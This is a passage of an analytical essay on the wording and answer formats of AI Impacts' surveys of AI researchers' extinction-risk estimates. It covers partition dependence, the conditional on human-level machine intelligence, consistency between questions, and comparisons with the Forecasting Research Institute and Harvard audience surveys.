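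Grace and colleagues compare answers to the impact question by workplace, region, seniority and how much people had thought about the subject, but not between the HLMI and FAOL groups. An analyst could make that comparison with the released data. If the 2,704 people who answered the impact question divide in the same proportions, the comparison could detect a difference of about four percentage points in the share who gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10%.

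Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the FAOL group has also spent several minutes thinking about jobs and has mostly settled on much later dates. If people in the HLMI group carry the clause over, as Hana might, their risk estimates will be too low. But expecting HLMI sooner could raise their estimates if they think an early arrival is more dangerous. These effects could cancel out, so finding no difference would not prove that respondents ignore the clause when they judge impact.

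AI Impacts could remove the ambiguity by instructing respondents, in the impact question, to include futures in which war, disaster or regulation delays HLMI. Giving this instruction to only a random half of respondents would also show whether it changes their answers.

### Assuming "unimpeded" development

A later survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), did add an assumption about the state of the world to a question about risk. It polled the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him and raised counterarguments.

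One adaptation of AI Impacts' first extinction question adds an instruction to assume that companies developing AI "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". This clarifies how to treat bans and pauses, which the disruption clause leaves unclear. It probably also pushes answers in the opposite direction from that clause, because respondents who ignore wars and collapses may consider HLMI safer, while those who ignore regulation will probably consider it more dangerous.

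The answers were far higher than those of AI researchers. Among the 89 people who completed the survey both before and after the talk, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. AI Impacts' respondents gave a median of 5% in 2023, when the question included no such assumption.

The added assumption can't explain the rise during the evening, because the audience saw the same wording both times. It may explain some of the difference from AI researchers, and Kestin and Soares say it may have pushed estimates upward. But they list several other possible causes:

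- The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and only 8 of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers.
- They picked one of seven ranges, while AI Impacts' respondents typed in a number.
- AI had advanced considerably in the more than two years between the surveys.

The wording alone could change estimates only to a limited extent. As with a fast takeoff, someone whose overall estimate is 5% could put the risk from unimpeded development at 50% only if she thought such development had at most a 10% chance of happening. If she gave it a 50% chance, she could put the risk at no more than 10%. The wording could therefore account for the whole difference only among people who were nearly sure that governments or others would step in.

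Kestin and Soares could have measured the assumption's effect by leaving it out for a random half of the audience. But with 129 people answering before the talk, only a large effect would have been distinguishable from chance.

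## How much depends on "extremely bad", "in the long run" and the answer format?

Two researchers can imagine the same future and still answer the impact question differently, because one calls that future "extremely bad" and the other calls it "on balance bad". They may also have different time spans in mind for "in the long run". Even if they agree on both points, they have to turn a vague worry into a percentage, and the answer format may affect which percentage they choose.

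### What counts as "extremely bad"?

The words "e.g. human extinction" give an example of the worst category but don't say where it begins. A respondent could reasonably include any of these futures:

- Everyone dies.
- AI systems take permanent control, but people live on, perhaps in comfort.
- A dictatorship uses AI to make itself impossible to overthrow.
- A war or an engineered disease kills half of humanity, and the survivors rebuild.
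- Machines do nearly all work, and most people lose their economic power for good.

Suppose a respondent, Ivan, gives a 1% chance to extinction, 1% to a permanent AI takeover, 1% to an unshakeable dictatorship and 2% to mass economic powerlessness. With these beliefs, he could answer 5% or 1% for "extremely bad". He answers 5% if he counts all four outcomes, and 1% if he counts only extinction and puts the other four percentage points under "on balance bad".

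Respondents also judge the "overall impact" of HLMI, so benefits can offset harms. Someone who expects AI to cause a disaster that kills millions but later cure most diseases might classify that future as "on balance good".

In the October 2025 *FAQ* from AI Impacts, Katja Grace lists this vagueness among the survey's most serious limitations. She writes that it's unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the fraction is low. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about other issues than about extinction.

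This seems to retreat from Grace's 2023 guess, in a post for AI Impacts, that many of the "extremely bad" answers referred to disasters on the level of human extinction. She based that guess on the similar answers to the extinction questions, which also cover permanent and severe disempowerment. The two statements are compatible if many respondents have disempowerment in mind. But the evidence that literal extinction makes up a low share is thin, consisting of scattered comments and anecdotes, and nobody has estimated the share.

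Grace thinks the distinction between "extinction" and "disempowerment" is unimportant for many purposes, but warns that the two words may bring different causes to mind. A government worried about extinction might start with engineered viruses, while one worried about disempowerment might start with how much authority people hand over to machines. People may also disagree about whether losing control is bad at all. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), asked 22 people when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, and some said they didn't necessarily see this as bad.

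### How long is the long run?

The impact question gives no end date, so one respondent may think about her grandchildren's lifetimes and another about the next thousand years. How much this matters depends on when they expect the danger. The table compares a respondent who thinks HLMI is dangerous only in its first 20 years, with a total risk of 5%, with one who thinks it carries a constant risk of 0.05% a year for as long as it exists.

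| Years after HLMI | Danger only in the first 20 years | Constant danger of 0.05% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 39% |

The two respondents give almost the same answer if both look a century ahead. Over 30 years the first seems more worried, and over a thousand years the second seems far more worried.

A longer horizon can also lower the probability someone gives to "extremely bad". A war that kills half of humanity would be extremely bad to someone looking 30 years ahead, but someone looking a thousand years ahead might expect a full recovery and put the same war in a milder category. Extending the horizon adds permanent disasters that happen late and may remove temporary ones that happen early.

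Rosenberg and colleagues' study, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, shows how much forecasts can depend on the outcome and time horizon in the question. They recruited eleven people concerned about AI risk, all experts in relevant fields, and eleven sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of skilled forecasting. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

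The main question was about an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the researchers defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They also asked about longer periods and about a broader set of bad outcomes caused by AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| What they estimated | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
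|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Any of the broader bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any of the broader bad outcomes by 3023 | 30% | 40% |

Broadening the outcome multiplied the sceptics' median by about 60, and extending the period by nine centuries multiplied it by another four. Together, the two changes only doubled the concerned group's median. The concerned group's median was more than 160 times the sceptics' on the narrowest question, but only a third higher on the broadest.

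A sceptic could defend very different answers to AI Impacts' question, depending on how she read it. She might answer 0%, after rounding, if she took "extremely bad" to mean extinction and "the long run" to mean this century, or 30% if she read both phrases broadly. A concerned participant's answer would vary much less between these readings, so the loose wording has the greatest effect on people who consider extinction unlikely.

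The sceptics expect the risk to come later because they think AI will take longer to become dominant. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. One sceptic said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He thought it would take time to develop such AI, more time for it to acquire the wrong aims, and even more time for it to kill everyone. Yet both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) lists as an open question the long gap sceptics expect between AI outperforming humans in this way and displacing them as the main force in the world.

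These figures come from 22 people whom the researchers chose for their disagreement with each other, so the figures can't show what AI Impacts' respondents meant. The participants also weren't told to assume that HLMI will exist, but they already considered very capable AI likely, so that assumption would probably change their answers much less than the definition of the outcome does.

### Five boxes that add up to 100%

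Someone with no idea what to expect might start with 20% in each of the five boxes, and someone with a vague idea might start there too and adjust too little.

Psychologists call this partition dependence, meaning that people's probabilities depend on how the questioner divides up the possibilities. When asked for the chance that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week, people tend to think of two possibilities (it will or it won't), and their answers drift towards a half. If they are asked instead for the chance that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, they tend to think of seven days and drift towards a seventh.

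In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen report five studies of this effect. It appeared for both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but even top experts in decision analysis showed it. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start with equal probabilities and then adjust them too little.

In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* (2025), Ding and Feldman repeated four studies that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003. The new sample was 603 Americans recruited online, according to Peer Community In, a peer-review service. Ding and Feldman found support for partition dependence, but describe it as "more nuanced and context-dependent than expected".

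A simple formula shows what this could do to a small probability. The psychological model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats a stated probability as a mixture of the person's support for the event and an equal share for every event on the list. Let b be what a respondent really believes about an extremely bad outcome, and w the weight of the equal share in her answer. With five boxes, she writes down

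answer = (1 − w) × b + w × 20%.

| Real belief | Answer if w is 5% | Answer if w is 10% | Answer if w is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Suppose people's answers move a quarter of the way from what they believe toward an even split across the five outcomes, which would give each outcome 20%. This raises the smallest estimates most in proportion. Someone who believes the risk is one in ten thousand would answer about 5%, which is 500 times too high, while someone who believes it is 5% would answer about 9%, which is less than twice as high. A 5% answer could therefore come from a person who sees almost no danger.

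That requires a strong pull, however. If equal shares had a weight above 25%, they would contribute more than five percentage points by themselves, and nobody could answer 5% or less. Since the median answer was 5%, the weight for at least half of the 2023 respondents can't have been higher than that, if the formula is right. Many people clearly moved a long way from 20%. Among all respondents, 36% gave zero to at least one of the two extreme outcomes, which the formula allows only if equal shares had no weight at all. (Some of these people may first have crossed out a box and then spread their points too evenly over the others.)

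The averages are closer to equal shares, since the 2022 means for the five boxes all lay between 14% and 26%. Such means could come from respondents who put about 20% in each box, or equally from a mix of optimists and pessimists with strong, opposite opinions. Answers near 20% may also be sincere. HLMI only has to be feasible, so it could exist without having much effect, and the median sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study gave a 20.4% chance that by 2100 powerful AI would exist but not be in wide use. A respondent with that view would have good reason to put about 20% under "more or less neutral".

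Changing the number of boxes would show how strongly the format pulls answers toward an equal split. Suppose a respondent believes the risk is 1%, but her answer gives 90% weight to that belief and 10% to an equal split across the boxes. With the present five boxes, she answers 2.9% for "extremely bad". If AI Impacts split that box into extinction, disempowerment and other disasters, making seven boxes, her total for those three would be 5.2%. With only two boxes, "extremely bad" and "anything else", she would answer 5.9% for "extremely bad". The slightly higher answers to the extinction questions, which ask for a single probability, fit this pattern but could have other causes.

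This probably affects AI researchers to some extent. They know a great deal about AI, which should help, but only about a tenth of them have taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

### A 2% median from the same five boxes

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues can serve as a check because it used the same five categories and examples, including "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Grace and colleagues report its medians in their review of earlier work.

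| Long-run impact | Median, Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Median, AI Impacts, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% |
| On balance good | 27% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 16% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 2% | 5% |

At least half of the 2019 participants answered 2% or less for the worst outcome. By the same formula, the pull toward equal shares had a weight of at most 10% in those answers. If the pull was no stronger for AI Impacts' respondents, a person who answered 5% in 2023 believed the risk was at least 3.3%. The five boxes may therefore inflate the median somewhat, but they probably don't account for most of it.

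Both surveys used the same format, so the format can't explain why the 2019 median was lower. The samples don't obviously differ either. Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 (20%) took part. In 2022, AI Impacts surveyed authors from the same two conferences, with a response rate of 17%, and got a median of 5%. A steady rise in concern over time doesn't explain the difference well, because the median in AI Impacts' 2016 survey was already 5%.

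The main known difference in wording is that Zhang and colleagues set a lower standard for human-level AI, so some of the gap may come from respondents picturing less powerful systems. Differences in the surrounding questions and in who responded may also have contributed.

The gap between 2% and 5% also looks larger than the difference in opinion behind it. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If nine in every hundred had answered 2% instead of 5%, that share would have been 49% and the median would have fallen below 5%. With about 500 people in the smaller survey, a difference of that size is probably too large to come from chance alone, but it doesn't mean one group of researchers was two and a half times as worried as the other.

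### Five per cent or one in 15 million

A far larger effect appeared in a survey of the public. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) ran it alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated catastrophic risks. They first asked 912 college graduates to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, they showed people ten events with known odds, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. People then estimated the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "1 in X".

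| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The 5% in this experiment covers extinction from any cause, though it is easy to confuse with AI Impacts' headline figure. For extinction from AI alone, the estimate dropped from 2%.

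The answer format barely changed the share of the danger that people attributed to AI. The median for AI was two fifths of the median for all causes in the first format and half of it in the second. The participants may have had a fairly stable view of which dangers are greater without having a stable view of how great each one is.

Neither set of answers is obviously right. People often see percentages used for events that could easily go either way, which may make 2% feel like the smallest serious answer. But examples such as lightning deaths and future presidents may suggest to people that they should give tiny odds. Karger and colleagues changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so their results can't show which change mattered more.

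Some people may also have misunderstood the new format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, because readers may take a larger X to mean a larger chance. It adds that frequencies can still work better than percentages for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals.

### Could AI researchers' 5% mean almost nothing?

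If AI researchers reacted as the public did, their 5% could mean they believe the risk is too small to matter. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely, and Grace gives several reasons in the *FAQ*.

She argues first that a person whose real guess was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%. Such a person seems unlikely to enter 5%. This is a good argument about people who have a definite, tiny probability in mind. For example, one sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study put the risk at 0.0000001%, and someone with that estimate would surely enter 0%.

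But the public experiment suggests that many people have no definite probability in mind. The same sample gave a median of 5% for extinction in one format and 1 in 15 million in the other. If respondents work out a number only when they see the question, they may write 5% to mean "unlikely, but not impossible". The five boxes could also turn a tiny probability into an answer of 5%, but only with the strongest pull that the formula allows.

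Grace also points out that many respondents gave higher answers, such as 10% or 50%. If people who answered 5% meant less than 1%, it is unclear what these respondents meant. She finds it implausible that they all meant minuscule chances, or that many of them sincerely meant more than 10% while hardly anyone sincerely meant about 5%.

The first possibility is implausible, but the second is less strange than it sounds. Researchers could fall into two camps, one that takes the danger seriously and one that considers it remote, with some of the second camp writing 5% just to acknowledge that the future is uncertain. People may also have their own habits in using percentages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that participants in the persuasion tournament who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for engineered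 diseases and nuclear weapons. General pessimism could explain this, but so could a habit of choosing larger numbers.

She adds that researchers have seen this extreme effect only once, as far as she knows, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. That is fair, so the experiment can't justify replacing 5% with one in millions. But her point doesn't show that AI researchers are unaffected. Grace and colleagues allow that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, though they think expertise and quantitative training may reduce it.

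Respondents who reported thinking a lot about how machines smarter than people would affect society gave risk estimates similar to or somewhat higher than the others'. Grace argues that if the low figures were people's considered views, those who had thought more should have moved towards them. The result counts against the idea that 5% is only a careless first guess. But people who worry about AI have more reason to think about it, so the comparison can't show how further thought would change the other respondents' estimates.

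Most of the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study were practised forecasters who had spent weeks on the question. Their median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, or about 1 in 830. That is far below 5%, though for a narrower outcome and a fixed period, and still 36,000 times the public's 1 in 30 million. Experience with small probabilities seems to make answers of a few per cent less common, but it doesn't bring estimates close to the public's lowest figures.

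This problem affects the median more than the higher estimates. About 20% of the 2023 respondents gave "extremely bad" at least 5% but less than 10%. If slightly more than two fifths of them actually meant less than 5%, the true median would be below 5%. That would not change the 38% who gave at least 10%, and someone who believes the chance is one in a million has no reason to write 10% just because the format calls for whole numbers.

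## Do answers with and without the condition fit together?

Asking people about the same danger twice can help show what they mean by their estimates. AI Impacts did this with nearly everyone in its 2023 survey. According to its *FAQ*, 97% of respondents answered the impact question, which assumes HLMI will exist, and 95% answered one of the three extinction questions, which don't assume this. The two sets of answers have similar medians but very different means.

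| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" impact, if HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Chance can't explain the gap between 9% and 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the 1,321 researchers' answers had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 23 percentage points. With that spread, the mean of 1,321 answers would typically vary by only about 0.6 points from one random sample to another.

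### What consistency requires

Let E now stand for extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI, with H still the existence of HLMI at some point. Anyone's overall probability of E is

P(E) = P(H) × P(E|H) + P(not H) × P(E|not H).

If only HLMI could cause such a catastrophe, the last term is zero, and P(E) can't be higher than P(E|H). A person who puts the risk at 5% if HLMI exists can't consistently put the overall risk at 8%. This limit also holds for groups, unlike the products of medians that were misleading for takeoff speed. If nobody's overall figure exceeds their conditional one, the overall figures can't have a higher mean or median than the conditional ones, or a larger share of answers of at least 10%.

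The medians pass this test, but the means do not. Suppose the average respondent gives HLMI a 90% chance of existing and has the same outcome in mind for both questions. Futures with HLMI then contribute 0.90 × 9%, or 8.1 percentage points, of the 16.2% total risk. The other 8.1 points must come from the 10% of futures without HLMI, so the risk in those futures would have to be 81%.

| Chance that HLMI will exist | Risk from futures with HLMI | Risk still to explain | Risk needed if HLMI never exists |
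|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 points | 11.7 points | 23% |
| 80% | 7.2 points | 9.0 points | 45% |
| 90% | 8.1 points | 8.1 points | 81% |
| 95% | 8.6 points | 7.7 points | 153% (impossible) |

The table treats averages as one person's beliefs, so it is only a rough guide. The survey has no question about the overall chance of HLMI, so nobody can tell which row is right. But the lower rows describe a strange view, in which the main reason HLMI might never be built is that weaker AI would already have destroyed or subdued humanity.

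On the broadest extinction question, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with 38% on the impact question. At least nine in every hundred must therefore have given 10% or more on the extinction question but not on the impact question. Anyone could find these respondents in the released data, but Grace and colleagues compare only the group results, and Kauk uses only the extinction answers. Each possible explanation for the gap predicts a different pattern in how individuals answered the two questions.

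### Is it the same outcome?

The extinction questions include "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A respondent who imagines people living comfortably under permanent AI rule might count that as disempowerment, but rate it "on balance bad" in the impact question. The mean probability for "on balance bad" was 18%, so the gap would close if two fifths of that went to futures the same respondents counted as disempowerment.

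The wording makes such a large share doubtful. "Similarly" implies something about as bad as extinction, which is hard to describe as merely "on balance bad". The category "extremely bad" can also include temporary disasters, which the extinction questions leave out, and this should make answers to the impact question higher, not lower.

If this explanation is right, a person's extinction answer should rarely exceed the total they gave to the two "bad" categories. Someone who gave 5% to "extremely bad", 15% to "on balance bad" and 40% to extinction would not fit the explanation, unless they thought disempowerment might be harmless or even welcome.

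### Could weaker AI be the danger?

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a report on technical research into extinction risk, raises the possibility of AI causing human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. This is more plausible under the strict definition of HLMI, because that definition also covers physical work.

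Respondents who believe this can give a higher answer on extinction without contradicting themselves. They also don't need the implausible 81%, because weaker AI could do damage before HLMI arrives, and a careful respondent might not count that damage as an impact of HLMI. The risk from weaker AI could then exist in futures with or without HLMI. Even so, the average respondent would have to attribute more than 7 percentage points of risk to weaker AI, almost as much as the 9% they attribute to HLMI.

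If this explanation is right, the gap should be larger among people who expect HLMI late, because weaker AI would have longer to do harm. An analyst could check this using the respondents who gave dates for HLMI.

### One box or five

Partition dependence would pull answers toward 20% for each of the five boxes in the impact question, but toward 50% in the extinction questions, where respondents type a single percentage for a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't.

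The difference between 20% and 50% is 30 points, so a pull toward equal shares would need a weight of 24% to produce the 7.2-point gap. If everyone felt a pull that strong, it would add 12 points to every extinction answer, so nobody could answer less than 12%. But 53% of respondents answered less than 10%.

The pull could still be strong for a minority. Some people write 50% when they mean "I have no idea", and the equivalent in the impact question is 20% in each of the five boxes. If 24% of respondents did both and everyone else gave matching answers, the means would differ by 7.2 points. The data would then contain a cluster of people who gave 50% for extinction and spread their points almost evenly over the boxes.

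Very high answers account for much of the gap. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of the extinction answers ran from 0% to 70%. The top 5% of respondents therefore gave at least 70%, which contributes at least 3.5 percentage points to the 16.2% mean. On the impact question, only one respondent in ten gave "extremely bad" a probability of 25% or more. These figures don't explain why the people with very high extinction estimates answered the two questions differently, but their answers for the other outcomes on the impact question would help. If they put most of the probability on "on balance bad", they probably had a different outcome in mind. If they put most of it on "extremely good", they may have misread a question.

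### What respondents had just read

Respondents see the impact question early and the extinction questions near the end. In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts places two sets of questions about AI safety just before the extinction questions. One begins with computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system with slightly wrong goals could do great harm, because "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The other is about how much society should prioritise safety research. Reading about a danger can make it easier to imagine, so this order might raise respondents' estimates of extinction risk.

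The 2023 data allow a partial test. That year 1,322 people answered whether Russell's argument points to an important problem, and 1,329 answered the question about priorities. These numbers add up to almost exactly the 2,650 people who finished the survey, so each person very probably received one set of questions or the other at random. If Russell's argument alarmed people, those who read it should give higher extinction answers than those who didn't. Among the 1,321 people who were asked the broadest extinction question, the comparison could reliably detect a difference of about 3.5 percentage points.

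Even if we found no difference, the order of the questions could still have affected the answers. The question about priorities lists "long-term existential risks from AI systems" as one subject of safety research, so everyone had read something about such risks by then.

### Ignoring the condition, or adding it

Some respondents may also have overlooked the condition in the impact question and given the probability that HLMI will both exist and turn out extremely badly. If only HLMI can cause the catastrophe, that probability equals the overall probability of catastrophe, so their two answers should be equal.

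The opposite mistake also leads to equal answers. The phrase "future AI advances" may make people picture human-level machines, so they estimate the risk as if HLMI were certain. AI Impacts' extinction questions don't rule this out, because they don't describe the world in which the advances happen. When Kestin and Soares adapted one of these questions for an audience at Harvard, they added their own assumption about that world.

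These mistakes could explain the gap in the means only if the same people made both, ignoring the condition where AI Impacts states it and adding it where AI Impacts doesn't. Their impact answer would then be P(H) × P(E|H) and their extinction answer P(E|H). Dividing the mean impact answer, 9%, by the mean extinction answer, 16.2%, puts P(H), the chance of HLMI, at only 56%. That is low for a group whose combined forecast reaches 80% by 2110, even allowing for the forecast's assumption that science continues undisrupted.

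Misreading the condition is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, but the equal medians don't show that people read it correctly. If someone is nearly sure that HLMI will exist and sees no danger without it, her probabilities with and without the condition are almost equal. After rounding, she gives the same answer to both questions whether or not she takes the condition into account.

Grace and colleagues' published figures conflict on whether the gap is smaller among people who have thought more about the subject. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions. In one table, the median for "extremely bad" among those who had "thought more" is 5%, which suggests a gap. In another, 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave "extremely bad" more than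 10%, which would put the median above 10%. If both tables cover the same group, they can't both be right. The 71% is also hard to reconcile with the total number of respondents who gave at least 10%. Together with the 34% reported for people who had thought little, it would account for nearly all of them, leaving almost none among those who had thought a moderate amount.

No single explanation easily explains the whole gap. Most plausibly, some respondents consider disempowerment less than "extremely bad", some worry about weaker AI, and some without a clear opinion give a higher number when they see one box instead of five.

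### A narrower danger with a higher probability

The answers about losing control of AI contain a second anomaly. Any catastrophe caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" is also caused by AI advances. Those advances could also lead to extinction in other ways, such as a war fought with AI that humans still control. A consistent person therefore can't give the narrower danger a higher probability. Yet people asked about loss of control gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the broader danger.

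The medians were also 10% and 5% in 2022, when AI Impacts suggested two explanations for the narrower question's higher median. One was noise, since only 162 people answered the narrower question and 149 the broader one. The other was the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how well it fits a familiar picture. "AI advances" is abstract, whereas machines escaping human control is a story most people know.

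The same pattern appeared in 2023 with more than four times as many people in each group, which makes chance a weaker explanation. If answers to the two questions were about equally spread out, chance alone would produce a 3.2-point difference in means less than one time in a hundred.

However, the medians make the effect look larger than it is. The share who gave at least 10% was 47% for the broader danger and 51% for the narrower one. The median doubled because that small difference pushed the share above half, and because many people choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%.

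A third possible explanation is that some respondents misread the question. It asks for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction" or similar disempowerment. Someone in a hurry could take the inability as given, though AI Impacts never stated it as a condition, and estimate only whether it would lead to extinction. A respondent who thinks there is a 20% chance that humans will be unable to control AI, and a 50% chance of extinction if so, should answer 10%, but on this reading would answer 50%. If many people did this, the narrower question should have attracted extra answers of 50% or more. If a vivid story raised the estimates instead, answers should be somewhat higher throughout the range.

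Each person answered only one of the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The random assignment makes it likely that the wording raised the answers, but it can't show how many people would give inconsistent answers if they saw both questions. Many would probably notice the problem and correct one number, but the survey can't show which one. The released data don't answer these questions either. An analyst could still make the comparison more precise by matching people from the two groups who gave the same answer to the impact question.

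### Robust, or insensitive?

In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Grace argues that the finding is robust because four differently worded questions produced similar medians of 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%. Grace and colleagues add that answers were similar across earlier surveys, regions and workplaces, and call this robust evidence that most AI researchers saw a "nontrivial risk" of extinction or a similar catastrophe.

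Similar answers can also be a bad sign. The four questions differ in their condition, outcome, cause and deadline, so careful respondents would not necessarily give the same number for each. Perhaps many researchers write 5% for any question that mentions AI and extinction, regardless of its details. *AI Impacts Survey*, a newsletter post by thezvi on the 2023 results, uses the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

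Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question lowered the mean estimate from 16.2% to 14.4%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% from 47% to 41%. Chance would produce a difference in shares that large only about one time in a hundred, so some respondents apparently took the deadline into account instead of giving the same number however the question was worded. A small drop is reasonable, because if most of the danger comes from HLMI, and HLMI will probably arrive by 2110, most of the risk should fall within a century.

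The loss-of-control answers are evidence on the other side, because they moved in a logically inconsistent direction. They also count against one of AI Impacts' own arguments. Grace argues in the *FAQ* that if people put the risk at 5% or more within 100 years, or from one specific cause, the group must put the risk from all causes at all times at 5% or more. By the same reasoning, a median of 10% for losing control should mean a median of at least 10% for AI advances in general. But when AI Impacts asked about AI advances in general, the median was 5%.

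The results support AI Impacts' modest claim better than they support any exact figure. Under every wording, at least 38% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, so concern is common among them. But the mean more than doubles between the impact question and the loss-of-control question, and most of the reasons have little to do with how dangerous AI is.

A better test of insensitivity would use a question whose answer should be much lower. AI Impacts could ask a random group of respondents for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment within ten years. The combined forecast in 2023 gave only about a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031, so respondents who mainly feared HLMI should have given far less than 5%. If the median were still 5%, the agreement between the existing questions would be very weak evidence that the answers are consistent.

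## Can the figure be turned into an overall risk or compared with other forecasts?

The survey's 5% is a risk on the assumption that HLMI exists. To get the chance that HLMI will exist and also turn out extremely badly, multiply it by the chance that HLMI exists:

P(E and H) = P(H) × P(E|H),

where E is an extremely bad long-run impact and H is the existence of HLMI at some point. Both numbers on the right have to come from the same person. An analyst should multiply each respondent's two probabilities first, and only then take the median or mean of the products. Three imaginary respondents show why the order matters.

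| | Chance of HLMI | Risk if HLMI exists | Overall risk from HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jana | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Karl | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Lena | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Median | 50% | 5% | 5% |

Their median overall risk is 5%. Multiplying the median chance of HLMI by the median risk gives only 2.5%, which none of them believes.

The product of the medians can also be too high. If Jana put the risk at 2%, Karl at 5% and Lena at 10%, the first two medians would still be 50% and 5%, with a product of 2.5%. But the overall risks would be 2%, 2.5% and 2%, with a median of 2%. Multiplying means can cause the same errors. The product of the means is 3.2% in both versions, while the mean overall risk is 3.5% in the first and 2.2% in the second.

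You can't tell from the headline figures how each respondent's two beliefs are paired, and AI Impacts collects only one of them, because it doesn't ask whether HLMI will ever exist. Its forecast of dates can't be used to work out that chance. Grace and colleagues base the forecast on 1,714 of their 2,778 respondents, all of whom had to assume undisrupted science. They also fit each person's dates with a gamma distribution, a curve that always rises to 100% eventually, so the combined curve implies that HLMI is certain to arrive, whatever the respondents thought.

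A respondent's overall risk from HLMI can't be higher than their answer to the impact question, so the median overall risk can't be above 5%. Since 58% of respondents answered 5% or more, the median would be at least 4% if no more than 8% of respondents gave HLMI less than an 80% chance. If everyone gave HLMI a 50% chance, the median would be 2.5%.

Even a perfect conversion would leave out disasters from AI below human level. The extinction questions are a more direct source for the overall risk from AI because they include no condition, so their answers need no multiplication.

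### A risk without a date

The impact question can't provide a risk of catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 because it gives no date for HLMI, for the catastrophe or for the end of "the long run". Suppose a respondent, Marek, is sure that HLMI will come, with a 60% chance by 2060 and a 75% chance by 2100, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% whenever it arrives. His risk of a catastrophe by 2100 is 3.75% if he thinks one would follow immediately, but 3% if he thinks it would take 40 years.

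| Time from HLMI to catastrophe | HLMI must arrive by | Chance of that | Risk of catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2100 | 75% | 3.75% |
| 40 years | 2060 | 60% | 3% |
| 100 years | 2000 | 0% | 0% |

Marek answers 5% to the impact question in every row. A newspaper that turned his answer into "a 5% risk this century" would add a deadline he never considered. AI Impacts' third extinction variant has a deadline, 100 years from October 2023, so it is better to compare with forecasts for 2100.

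### Other estimates

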